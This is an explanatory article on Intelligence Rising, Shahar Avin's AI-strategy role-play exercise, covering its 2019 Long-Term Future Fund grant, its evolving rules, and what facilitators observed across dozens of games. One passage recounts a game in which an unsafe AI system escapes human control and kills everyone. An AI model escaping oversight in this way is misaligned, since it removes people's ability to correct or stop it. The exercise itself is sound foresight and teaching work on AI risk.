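# Intelligence Rising: Shahar Avin's AI role-play exercise and the 2019 grant that supported it

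## The 2019 grant and the exercise it was meant to expand

Intelligence Rising is a role-play exercise about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). For a few hours, players act as political leaders and technology executives racing to build ever more powerful AI. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, began developing it with colleagues after a small trial in 2017. In spring 2019, when the exercise still had almost no fixed rules, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Avin $40,000 to expand it. The LTFF is a fund of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. It supports work on humanity's long-term prospects, mainly on catastrophic risks.

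Avin works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. His doctorate is in the history and philosophy of science. According to the University of Cambridge's *Shahar Avin* page, he looks for ways to prevent such risks by organising workshops, building computer models of interacting agents and "frequently asking naive questions".

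### Role-play and wargames

In a role-play exercise, people take the parts of decision-makers and act out how a situation might unfold. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) adds that the acting must be realistic, since the aim is to see what future might follow if those decision-makers pursued certain strategies. The paper traces the best-known form, the wargame, to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, where two teams of officers fought over territory on a map and learned strategy without anyone getting hurt. Designers later extended the method to diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations, and companies adopted it to rehearse moves against competitors.

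Wargames vary widely in scale. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) place the decision game at the small end. Players read a prompt, answer questions about what they would do and discuss their reasons, within an hour or two. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week, may take a year to plan and needs a staff of note-takers and adjudicators, who rule on what each move leads to. The tabletop exercise falls between the two. It is a role-play of a few hours with some fixed rules, and one facilitator can often run the session, decide what the players' actions lead to and narrate the result alone.

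Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise that its designers meant mainly for teaching. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that tabletop exercises often simplify situations that only a full-scale wargame could simulate closely.

### From a three-person game to a method

The exercise goes back to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tried out a role-play about AI strategy with Avin, who was visiting the institute. AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and others might steer the development of AI. The game had three players and, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, "did not end well".

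The accounts differ slightly on credit and dates. CSER says Avin conceived the tool, inspired by the Oxford game, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues say all three men first explored the idea. Both accounts also mention 2018 as the start of development. Most likely, the 2017 game was a one-off and work on a repeatable exercise began the following year, though neither account says this explicitly.

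Avin ran the exercise in free form for about two years, during which Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox joined him. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they had the time and imagination for. The results depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world works. By the time of the 2020 paper, Avin and colleagues had tested the game at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each.

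Avin gave his reasons for favoring role-play in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods first published in 2019 and later reprinted in a book. It compares nine kinds of tool for thinking about where AI might lead. Fiction is imaginative, but its writers have to entertain, and they tend to give AI a body because a robot is easier to picture than an algorithm. Specialists writing from within one discipline argue well but predict poorly. Surveys of experts record what they believe but not why. Extrapolation from past data fails when progress jumps or speeds up further progress.

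Most of these methods also leave the audience passive. Video games are more interactive, and Avin had helped make one, a 2017 modification of the strategy game *Civilization V* in which a player can win by building a superintelligence but risks building an unsafe one that destroys everything. Role-play goes further by letting people work out a future together, rather than play alone within a finished design. A scenario can also include results from the other methods, such as trend data or expert opinion. Avin found few role-plays about AI, and thought that those sold to hobbyists might share the faults of fiction.

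Avin argued that realistic, well-informed role-plays were getting too little attention, though he did not rank role-play above everything else. Gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail a session, and much depends on the facilitator's skill and on who takes part. According to a note at the head of the reprint, the finding that role-plays were neglected "led directly" to Intelligence Rising. That oversimplifies the sequence, because the Oxford game came before the survey. The survey is better read as Avin's case for turning improvised games into a proper system.

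### When role-play suits a problem

Avin and colleagues set out five conditions under which a role-play is worth running. Three come from the policy scholar Edward Parson, who had in mind high-stakes problems too complex for standard decision-making methods.

Parson first requires that the key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents. AI easily meets this condition, because what a company builds depends on what its rivals are building and what its government permits, and the government in turn watches other governments. Parson also requires that the available choices be ambiguous or poorly known. Nobody has a settled list of what a state can do about a powerful AI company, and players in the early games tried taxing companies, breaking them up, lobbying, poaching researchers and spying. Finally, many complex organisations may have to work together. For AI, these include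 ministries, armed forces, corporations and bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations.

The forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong supplied the other two conditions. One is that people expect large changes, since a forecaster can predict small ones by extending past trends. The game takes this to an extreme with radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced AI that players can build. Gruetzemacher and colleagues define it by comparison with farming and the steam engine, which brought about the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They class electricity and the internal combustion engine as only transformative. CSER adds that the change must be practically irreversible, affect most important parts of life, and be extreme enough to alter how people measure progress or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent.

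Armstrong's other condition is conflict between the decision-makers. Rivalry between the United States and China, and between the leading AI companies, meets this condition. Avin and colleagues value conflict partly because an opponent forces players to be inventive, and without one a game rarely reaches the surprising cases that make the method worthwhile.

Parson's conditions hold for AI on almost any view of the technology, but Armstrong's are more demanding. Experts disagreed sharply in 2020 about whether and how soon AI would transform society, and Avin and colleagues conceded that the game assumes fairly rapid progress. They chose the fast timeline partly because role-play is good for exploring large, uncertain effects and partly because it made sessions livelier. Conflict is also both a reason for using role-play and something the designers build in, by giving teams opposed aims and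 scarce resources. Competition between players is therefore weak evidence that real governments and companies would compete.

Some evidence suggests that role-play can beat armchair forecasting. Avin and colleagues cite work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Armstrong on how well people predict decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups who took on the roles and dealt with one another came much closer to what the real parties had decided. Those predictions could be checked against known outcomes, but a game about RTAI has none. Avin and colleagues' literature review also includes a 1961 experiment in which people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had been told to play. They suggest larger and more varied groups as a remedy.

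### The grant

The LTFF opened applications for about a month in early 2019, then reopened them for two more weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Its managers recommended 23 grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion. A private donor funded two of these instead, leaving 21 recipients and a total of $875,150, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement. Avin's $40,000 was a little under 5% of that total, close to the average grant of about $41,700 and above the median of $30,000.

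Each applicant described their project in one line. Avin's aims were "scaling up scenario role-play for AI strategy research and training" and improving the pipeline through which new researchers enter the field.

Matt Wage, one of the fund's managers, explained the decision in two sentences. The money would help Avin hire an academic research assistant and cover "other miscellaneous research expenses". Wage wrote that the managers thought well of Avin's past work, citing one report as an example, and that "multiple people we trust recommended that we fund him". He did not mention role-play. Avin stated the grant's aims and Wage stated its intended use, but neither explained how the two were connected. An assistant could plausibly have served both aims, but Wage set no target for the number of games or new researchers against which the grant could later be judged.

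Wage linked to the report without giving its title. It was probably *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study of how people might misuse AI. The University of Cambridge highlights two influential reports on which Avin was co-lead author, and the other dates from 2020, after the grant. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019), which covers November 2018 to April 2019, also records that Avin and a colleague, Haydn Belfield, used the 2018 report's recommendations when they advised the European Union's expert group on AI. If this is the right report, it was good evidence that Avin could bring experts together and produce influential policy research, but it had little bearing on whether he could design a game.

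Some other grants in the round came with far more explanation. Oliver Habryka, another manager, wrote several hundred words on a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, including an extract from the application, his reasons for enthusiasm and possible concerns. Even the smallest grant, $10,000 to Orpheus Lummis for self-study, got a longer account than Avin's, although Habryka wrote that it was the grant he had least confidence in. The managers explained that the length of a write-up depended on how much time its author had, so the contrast means little. Wage was almost as brief about a biosecurity summit and a postdoctoral post at Harvard. Relying on trusted advisers was not unusual either, and Habryka wrote that he was mostly deferring to others on Turner's research. Because Avin's write-up was so brief, the public record contains no doubts about his project and no argument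 for role-play as a method.

Habryka also posted the recommendations on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where commenters argued at length about a plan to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to mathematics olympiad contestants, a grant to someone recovering from burnout, and how much it helped an applicant to know the managers. Avin's grant was not a focus of the dispute. It was not among the eleven grants that one critic objected to individually.

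The fund gives 21 March 2019 as the payout date, but its managers published their recommendations in April, when the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that had to approve the grants, was still carrying out its checks. So 21 March is probably the formal date of the round, not the day Avin received the money. The payment can't be dated more precisely than spring 2019.

### What the grant can have caused

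The exercise was more than a year and a half old by then, so the grant can't have created it or paid for most of the free-form period. The first structured version followed in September 2019, when Avin and a wider group of collaborators met at the Future of Humanity Institute for a design workshop.

In the 2020 paper, Avin and colleagues thank the LTFF for a grant to Avin that supported the game. Five years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that the LTFF had provided the initial funding for their research and that a donation from Ramana Kumar had followed. Neither acknowledgement gives the amount or explains how the money was spent. It is reasonable to think the grant helped pay for turning free-form role-play into a game with rules. It is much harder to tell whether that would have happened without the grant, because Avin already had a university post, interested collaborators and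 experience from dozens of sessions.

According to CSER, the project had no name until Avin received a "seed grant" and began to work with people from several universities and from outside academia, after which it became Intelligence Rising. CSER doesn't say who gave the grant or when, but it was probably the 2019 LTFF grant. The LTFF was the project's first funder, and the new name was in use by February 2020, when it appeared in the address of a sign-up page printed in the conference paper.

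## How the game is played and how its rules changed

### The free-form game

Until mid-2019, all the games were free-form. Avin and colleagues describe players taking the roles of ministers, generals, chief executives, academics, campaigners and officials of the European Union or the United Nations. Where possible, the facilitator agreed the roles and the opening scenario with the players beforehand. For some games, the facilitator talked to each player for 15 to 30 minutes about the strategic questions that interested them. For others, the facilitator listed the roles and asked players to read up on them.

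A game ran for four to eight turns. Each turn stood for one or two years, so a game covered 4 to 16 years. It could start as early as 2020 or as late as 2028. In each turn, players negotiated and chose secret and public actions, and then the facilitator told them how the world had changed. The facilitator sometimes used a random number generator to decide an action's outcome. Players had to pursue their character's goals within realistic limits, but without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought only 10% likely.

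In one game in Cambridge, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. At the end of the game, set in 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, a universal basic income kept the population mostly content, and China was about to send 10,000 people to a small city on Mars. Several sources had told the press that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, existed. Their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

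Every game ended with a debrief. The facilitator revealed anything still hidden, and players judged how well they had met their characters' goals. They also discussed what had surprised them and recorded any rulings they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues considered this crucial, partly because it exposed the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

A single session of the free-form game often touched on five or more topics from a list that included espionage, unemployment, religion and social robots. But Avin and colleagues found it hard to see patterns across sessions. If a treaty held in one game and collapsed in another, the cause could be the players, the choice of roles, the starting date or the facilitator's opinion of treaties.

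### Four teams and a technology tree

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox worked with Eran Dror and Anders Sandberg on the first structured version of the game at the Oxford workshop, a five-day "design sprint" in September 2019. According to CSER, the new rules made sessions more consistent, helped a wider range of people take part fully and required less expertise from the facilitator.

The designers cut the cast to four teams of two. The US and Chinese governments each had a president and a defence chief, while the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI research. This let the designers look at relationships that interested them, between the two leading AI powers and between states and companies. Experience also supported the choice, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in free-form games, players who could neither build advanced AI nor directly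 govern it had few useful moves and rarely affected the outcome. With this cast, however, the game shows AI only from the viewpoint of the powerful, which Avin and colleagues list among its shortcomings.

Research now followed a technology tree, in which players had to complete earlier advances before attempting later ones. Each team had a limited amount of "talent" and divided it every turn between basic research and applications such as products. A team rolled one die for each unit of talent it put into a project. The designers made talent scarce so that teams would compete for it. The scarcity also made teams choose, as real companies must, between risky research that might be transformative and products that would earn money soon.

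Anything outside research was a policy action, and each team could take only two per turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that this limit made attention scarce. A government that used both actions on a trade dispute and an election campaign had none left for AI safety that turn, however much its players cared about it.

All teams committed to their moves before learning what the others had chosen, and the facilitator then resolved all the moves together. The designers give no reason for this rule, but it stops teams from waiting to see what their rivals do. Teams could also keep policy actions or research secret, and the facilitator then told them the results privately. Secrecy helped the designers explore another of their questions, why actors hide research and how others respond when they suspect it.

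Each team also had scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Policy actions could raise or lower these scores, which helped determine whether later actions worked and gave the facilitator a basis for decisions besides personal opinion. The four scores and the two-action limit come from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' later account of the same version. The 2020 paper mentions neither, but it does describe a measure called "world chaos", which represented the side effects of AI, including the danger that excitement about the technology would distract governments from problems such as climate change.

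### The online game

A second design sprint followed in Oxford in February 2020. The team then moved online because of the pandemic, and testing of an internet version began that April, mainly on Google Slides and the chat service Discord. When in-person games resumed in 2022, players still used these digital materials on laptops or phones.

The new version had a simpler technology tree. In the tabletop game, the number of possible projects had grown so fast that some players chose at random or took the first one that seemed good enough. The online tree had only two lanes. One covered language and models of how the world works, and the other covered reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex settings. At the fourth and highest level, research led to two kinds of RTAI. One was AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues its own goals. The other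 was comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a broad collection of specialised systems that together can do almost any task.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, shows how the cards work. The technology General Language Model gives a team one more unit of talent. A related product, Prompt Continuation, adds one point of budget, and a related capability, Automated Propaganda, adds one point of soft power. Research therefore provides resources for further research, and a team that gets ahead early has more to use later.

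The facilitator resolves actions with six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success. One die succeeds a third of the time. If a project needs only one success, two dice give a 56% chance, three give 70% and five give 87%. A team with five units of talent can therefore put them all into one project that is fairly likely to succeed, or split them between two projects that are each less likely to succeed.

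The online version also had formal conditions for winning and losing. A team won if it safely developed AGI or CAIS, or if one of its four scores was three points above the next highest and stayed there for a full turn, which gave rivals a last chance to react. Everyone lost if global stability fell to zero or if a team developed either technology without adequate safety measures. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss even though no rule requires it.

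New AI applications come with predefined "concerns", harmful consequences that players can try to reduce. Global stability starts at seven out of ten and falls when nobody addresses these concerns or when the United States and China act against each other. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and leave governments to deal with the consequences, unless the governments regulated early or invested in foresight. So when governments in the game struggle to keep up, it is partly because of the rules.

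A US election takes place every two turns, or four game years. A dice roll decides it, but the facilitator also considers the economy, unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and other circumstances. The Chinese team has no equivalent mechanism for a sudden change of leadership.

Another optional rule, the defection check, applies to treaties. After teams sign an agreement on AI, the facilitator secretly asks each team whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties put more work into verifying the agreement. Without the defection check, players could treat a treaty as settled once everyone had signed it.

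A team that deploys RTAI faces the safety check. It can prepare by researching the safety technologies on the tree, but even a patient team in a world with a working treaty usually has to roll. If several teams deploy RTAI in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had, hypothetically, an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64% with two systems and 51% with three.

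CSER says many of these changes were meant to keep the exercise focused on its main purposes and to make it easier to evaluate.

### Later versions

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, drawing on a growing body of research on governing the most advanced AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't explain its rules, and they excluded games that used it from their analysis. Judging by the technology tree, it presumably gives players a structured set of policies to pursue. The designers also created a separate mechanism for computing power after a participant asked for one. Until then the game had treated computing power, data and researchers as a single resource.

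The companies that players represent have changed with the industry. Some games had a Microsoft or Baidu team, and Microsoft was included mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players could represent OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, and larger groups could add another firm such as Google. A game took four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten it further had failed. He also preferred to run games in person, because online players tended to get distracted and answer their emails.

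CSER lists five versions of the game for different audiences, so the newer rules didn't simply replace the old ones. The versions are the online game, the tabletop game, an educational board game, and two free-form role-plays, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen the exercise since 2022.

Players have also made their own versions. *AGI development role playing game*, a post on the EA Forum, describes an unofficial variant for 8 to 20 people, with five rounds of three years each. It adds a team of researchers who try to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and gives every team secret goals and weaknesses. It has no technology tree or dice, which makes it similar to the original free-form game. The 2026 documentary *Intelligence Rising* also centres on a wargame, but the British Council's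 film listing credits that game's design to Marc Warner, a technology founder, so there is no good reason to count it as a version of Avin's.

### One turn from negotiation to resolution

According to the slides, each round takes about 30 minutes and a game has four to six rounds. The example turn below follows the online rules, and most of its policy actions come from examples in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' paper. The amounts of talent and power, the dice rolls and the results are invented. To fill gaps in the published rules, the example also assumes that a team rolls one die for each point of power it commits and that one success is enough unless another team resists.

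It is the second turn. Alphabet published General Language Model in the first turn, so every team can now build on it. Global stability is still at seven.

The teams begin by negotiating. The US team offers to admit more foreign AI researchers if Alphabet puts some of its talent into safety, and Alphabet agrees. The US and China also promise each other that they will do safety research. Meanwhile, China and Tencent, worried about Alphabet's lead, plan to break into its network. Each team then commits to two policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns all its talent.

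| Team | Move | Dice | Roll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Public: more visas for AI researchers | 2 soft power | 5, 2 | Success |
| United States | Public: a law requiring labels on AI-written political messages | 3 soft power | 4, 3, 1 | Failure |
| United States | Public: safety research | 2 talent | 6, 4 | Success |
| China | Public: investment in chip factories | 3 budget | 6, 4, 2 | Success |
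| China | Secret: spying on Alphabet's research | 4 cyber power, plus 1 from Tencent | 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 | Two successes |
| China | Public: safety research | 2 talent | 3, 1 | Failure |
| Alphabet | Public: research centres in Europe and Africa | 3 budget | 4, 3, 1 | Failure |
| Alphabet | Secret: network defence | 2 cyber power | 5, 4 | One success |
| Alphabet | Public: Prompt Continuation | 3 talent | 6, 3, 2 | Success |
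| Alphabet | Secret: the next language technology | 2 talent | 5, 1 | Success |
| Tencent | Public: scholarships, and recruitment through its video games | 2 budget | 5, 3 | Success |
| Tencent | Secret: help with China's spying | 1 cyber power | Included in China's roll | Success |
| Tencent | Public: Prompt Continuation | 3 talent | 4, 2, 1 | Failure |

The facilitator announces the public results first. The new visas bring one unit of talent to the United States, and the facilitator gives it to Alphabet because most of the new arrivals want to work there. China gains a unit from its chip factories, and Tencent gains one from its recruitment drive. Alphabet's product earns it a point of budget but creates a concern about disinformation. The US law that would have dealt with that concern has failed in Congress, so global stability drops to six.

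The other results stay private. Alphabet learns that its secret research has succeeded. China and Tencent learn about the project too, because their spying beat Alphabet's defence by two successes to one. If the side with more successes wins, five dice beat two about 65% of the time. China and Tencent also find out that Alphabet has put no talent into safety, despite its promise to the US team. They can expose Alphabet, blackmail it or keep watching, while the US team still believes the deal is holding.

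Because this is the second turn, an election follows. The facilitator weighs the unresolved disinformation problem against the government's record, then rolls dice. If the president's party loses, the same US players must represent the other party and decide whether to keep the previous administration's promise to China.

### What the facilitator still decides

The illustration needed so many assumptions because the rules leave a lot to the facilitator, who judges how difficult an action is, what it achieves if it succeeds and whether anyone notices it. The facilitator can also introduce outside events, such as a breakthrough by a company that no team controls, and then has to turn all the results into a coherent story.

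Facilitators have wide discretion over nationalisation. They usually allow the Chinese government to take over an AI company, but a US team must pass extra checks. One tests the country's internal stability, to represent opposition in Congress. Another pits the government's soft power against the company's, to represent a legal challenge. These rules are reasonable guesses about the two political systems, but they make nationalisation easier for China from the start. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators handled nationalisation somewhat differently. The facilitators shared their experiences after games and made small changes to the rules as a result.

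Facilitators also differed over how to determine whether an advanced AI system was safe. The slides warn players against "insufficient safety measures" without defining sufficient ones, so the facilitator has to judge how much a team's safety research should count. In almost every game, the facilitator also gives a team that is about to deploy RTAI an explicit chance to wait. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll decides the outcome for every player, and the odds may depend on who is running the game.

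## What happened in the games

Most sessions before 2020 were free-form and varied too much to compare. Avin and colleagues drew the first patterns they reported from the few games they had played with structured rules. In almost all of those games, players kept putting every resource they could spare into pursuing more advanced AI, even when they couldn't tell what the next advance would be worth, and even after earlier ones had proved risky or destabilising.

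Teams often had to cooperate on safety for everyone to reach a good outcome. They agreed more easily when they started early, when the players were already inclined to cooperate, or when a shared threat appeared, such as an unsafe technology close to completion. They sometimes forgave earlier spying, sabotage and poaching when faced with such a threat.

The rules were partly why teams constantly pursued better AI. Teams could spend talent only on research or products, so a team that wanted to slow down had little else to do with its talent.

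### The Singapore Agreement

The facilitator and several players of one online game later wrote about it in detail. The US government had two players, while China, Alphabet and Tencent had one each.

The US team wanted an international agreement to share safety research and halt work on more capable AI. It got one after about six years of game time. The players called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they negotiated it. Under the agreement, the United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all safety research would be public. A naval standoff near Taiwan almost ended the talks. China backed down after the facilitator announced that each side had sunk a ship and that there would be no AI negotiations that round.

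The agreement didn't bind companies that no team controlled, and the facilitator had those companies keep advancing. It also didn't stop China, which had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn. An early draft would have banned Chinese hacking and taken a point of cyber power from China. The Chinese player left that line out of the next draft, and the US player, short of time, signed without noticing.

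When China came close to winning on cyber power alone, the US team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into an autonomous cyber weapon. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, which put AGI within its reach. Its player had wanted to do this in secret but hadn't understood how secret actions worked. The US team had already used both its policy actions, and it did nothing in the roughly two minutes it had to object.

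China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters with military force and its servers with cyber power. The facilitator had told the Chinese player privately that other countries would condone the use of force. Alphabet, left with one unit of talent, rolled for AGI and failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China's cyber advantage survived and gave it control. The Chinese team spent years checking the safety of a CAIS system, then rolled successfully and established communist rule over the world.

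The players chose to break the agreement, but the facilitator decided that outside companies would ignore it and that the world would tolerate an attack on California. Alphabet was stopped by a dice roll. One of the US players also blamed the victory conditions, under which either one team won or everyone lost. The player had wanted to cooperate, but the game didn't reward cooperation. The facilitator thought Alphabet's open violation was unrealistic and called the session the most entertaining since the game had moved online, so it was probably not typical.

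### Three facilitators' memories of 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for recurring patterns across many games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox had run 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, organised the study and had not facilitated any of the games.

Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing its main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured. They did so for only 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. Saeri gave the three facilitators the forms from their own games to refresh their memories. Each then separately listed what policymakers should know, what had recurred in the games and how their views had changed. Finally, Saeri led a session in which the three grouped their answers.

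The results are therefore what three people remember of games they ran. They mostly describe how often things happened with phrases such as "quite a few games" or "a large minority", so a reader can't tell whether "quite a few" means eight games or twenty.

Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 participants each. Existing groups arranged the other 38, which had 4 to 20 participants and usually 8 to 12. University courses accounted for seven of these games, think tanks or NGOs for seven, student groups for six, non-academic training courses for six, and AI companies for four. The paper's text gives 22 paid and 17 unpaid games for these 38, but the appendix lists one of the paid games as a conference game, which leaves 21 paid.

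Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere and eight entirely online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that at least 39 games included some participants with expert knowledge, but they count people who were still training to work in AI development or governance. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players already worked in those fields.

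### Spying, blocs and attacks from behind

Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events in the games. Teams stole research findings or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and the victims often found out only near the end of the game. By then, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft could change who was ahead in the AI race within a turn.

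The rules encourage spying. Cyber power has its own score, teams can act in secret, and stealing research is a quick way to catch up. The amount of spying in the games is thus weak evidence about how much real states would spy. The failure of so many teams to protect their work is more interesting, because they could have spent actions on defence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that unsuspecting players were frequently "blindsided" late in the game.

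Teams formed blocs along national lines. The Chinese government and its technology company often behaved as one team. Their players spent most turns planning at the same table, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American companies usually sided with their government, but they wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and they deceived it much more often than the Chinese company deceived its own. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then continues the work in secret. Having only two countries with one company each makes blocs likely, but the Chinese and American blocs differed mainly because of how the players saw the two countries.

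In most games, governments raced each other indirectly, by funding their companies or buying from them. In a large minority of games, the two states competed directly, often after nationalising a company.

In quite a few games, the bloc that had fallen behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching RTAI. The attacks were often cyber operations, but some teams sent troops, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was a frequent flashpoint. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded to seize the chip factories. Losing the factories slowed the American companies but didn't stop them. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved an ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave everyone a reason to hurry.

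These attacks made the three facilitators more worried about a real war over AI. They argue that a state might see a rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence, and that an agreement guaranteeing each side's autonomy could remove the motive to strike first. The argument is plausible, but the games are weaker evidence for it than they seem. When a team wins by deploying safe RTAI, its rivals lose, so a team about to lose has little reason to hold back. Real governments have more reason to, because they have cities and populations to protect and will still have to govern after the crisis.

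Only a few games produced an agreement to slow the development of RTAI or to build it jointly. In those games, at least one party usually cheated, generally one with a lot of research capacity. The optional defection check may have contributed, since privately asking every team whether it wants to cheat also reminds it that it can, but the players still made the choice themselves. There were too few agreements to tell much about how often real ones would fail.

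### Slow governments and falling stability

In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could respond. Government teams tended to deal with problems that AI had already caused, and struggled to think of inventive regulations. Some were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or nearing RTAI. Other teams acted firmly on safety early in the game and then turned to something else. AI became the deciding issue in a US presidential election in only a few games, and only at the end.

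Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that global stability tends to fall during a game, for example from seven to two or three by turn four. Some decline follows almost automatically from the rules, which let companies outrun any government that doesn't act early. It would therefore be circular to use that decline as evidence that real governments will be too slow. The narrower result that came from the players' own choices is that governments seldom took the chance to get ahead that the rules gave them, even though many players knew the field well.

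### Early pauses and last-minute refusals

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that no team in the 43 games chose to delay deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators nearly always offered the chance. Companies would spend much of a game telling governments that safety was important but neglect it themselves until the end, when they hurried to fill the gaps.

They also report that pausing AI development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS frequently led to better outcomes. The two findings are compatible because they concern different moments. During an early pause, no team has a finished system, so nobody gives up an immediate victory, and everyone gains time to check that the technology is safe. By the final turn, several teams may be ready to deploy, and a team that waits may lose to a rival whose system is no safer. The session is also nearly over, so a cautious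 team has few turns left to benefit from waiting.

The end of the Singapore Agreement game fits this explanation. China spent years on safety checks only after it had crippled its competitors and could wait without falling behind.

Pauses may not be the cause of better endings. Players who agree on one early may be unusually cooperative and might have done well anyway. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games included a pause, and they call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

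The players' refusal to wait is stronger evidence about behaviour than the slowness of governments, because the players could have waited and chose not to. Many of them also knew the arguments about AI risk, but the rules put anyone who waited at a disadvantage. This suggests only that knowing about a danger doesn't reliably make people stop when a rival is close behind.

A later game, described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025), went the same way. Gruetzemacher facilitated the game in Paris, and the twelve players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. The US team blocked all chip exports to China, and Gruetzemacher told the players that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. On the turn when human-level AI came within reach, no team put any resources into safety, and Gruetzemacher warned them that a catastrophe was only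 a matter of time. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful system without being sure it was safe. The system escaped human control and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

The players decided to deploy the system despite the warning. The nanotechnology reflects the facilitator's choices more than theirs, because the facilitator narrates what an unsafe system does. TIME also points out that the game's makers expect powerful AI to arrive within a few years and to be very dangerous, and that they built this view into the rules.

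### Washington and Beijing as players imagined them

US elections often disrupted the games. American teams spent turns trying to win the elections, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and more consistent. When China won, the teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could.

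These findings are best read as a record of how a mostly Western group of players pictures the two countries. The participants tended to be young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Even US citizens found it hard to switch from a president of one party to a president of the other, as an election during a game can require. How much the change disrupted a game depended on how players portrayed the new president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute the varied portrayals of Republican presidents to real uncertainty about what such a president would do, but the variation could just as well reflect how little the players knew about Republican politics.

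The rules also helped China look steady, because it faces no elections and can nationalise companies more easily. The Chinese player in the Singapore Agreement game cultivated a responsible image while secretly preparing for cyberwar. Looking back, the player thought real Chinese officials would be less calculating abroad and more concerned with keeping their positions at home.

Gruetzemacher gave the election finding more weight. In March 2025, six weeks into Donald Trump's second term, he told Axios that a new government in Washington can strongly affect the race, and that this was already happening. He may have been right, but the evidence would have to come from what the administration did, because a game in which players act out their expectations of a Republican president can't confirm those expectations.

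The three facilitators, who describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, also became less opposed to the idea of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They would prefer such a victory to a global catastrophe. Part of this shift presumably came from watching players portray a careful China year after year, so it has the same weakness as those portrayals.

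### How far the findings can be trusted

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The same three people designed the game, ran it, supplied the evidence and helped write the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they admit they pushed the story in particular directions, both openly and unintentionally. They exchanged notes throughout, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Facilitators received a fixed fee for paid games, although they often waived it.

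The game cast large companies as the leading developers, although in real life start-ups built many of the most innovative systems. Facilitators could introduce a start-up as an outside shock, but start-ups had no larger role. Players with technical training focused on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused on regulation and markets, so a different mix of participants might have produced different patterns.

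Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend the findings by arguing that knowledgeable players made the moves and stories more realistic. They also found the technology tree surprisingly accurate. The designers had deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to show players that progress might surprise them, but by 2024 the real pace was closer to the game's than they had thought likely. This supports the technology tree, but it doesn't validate the behaviour of governments in the game, which came from other rules and from the players.

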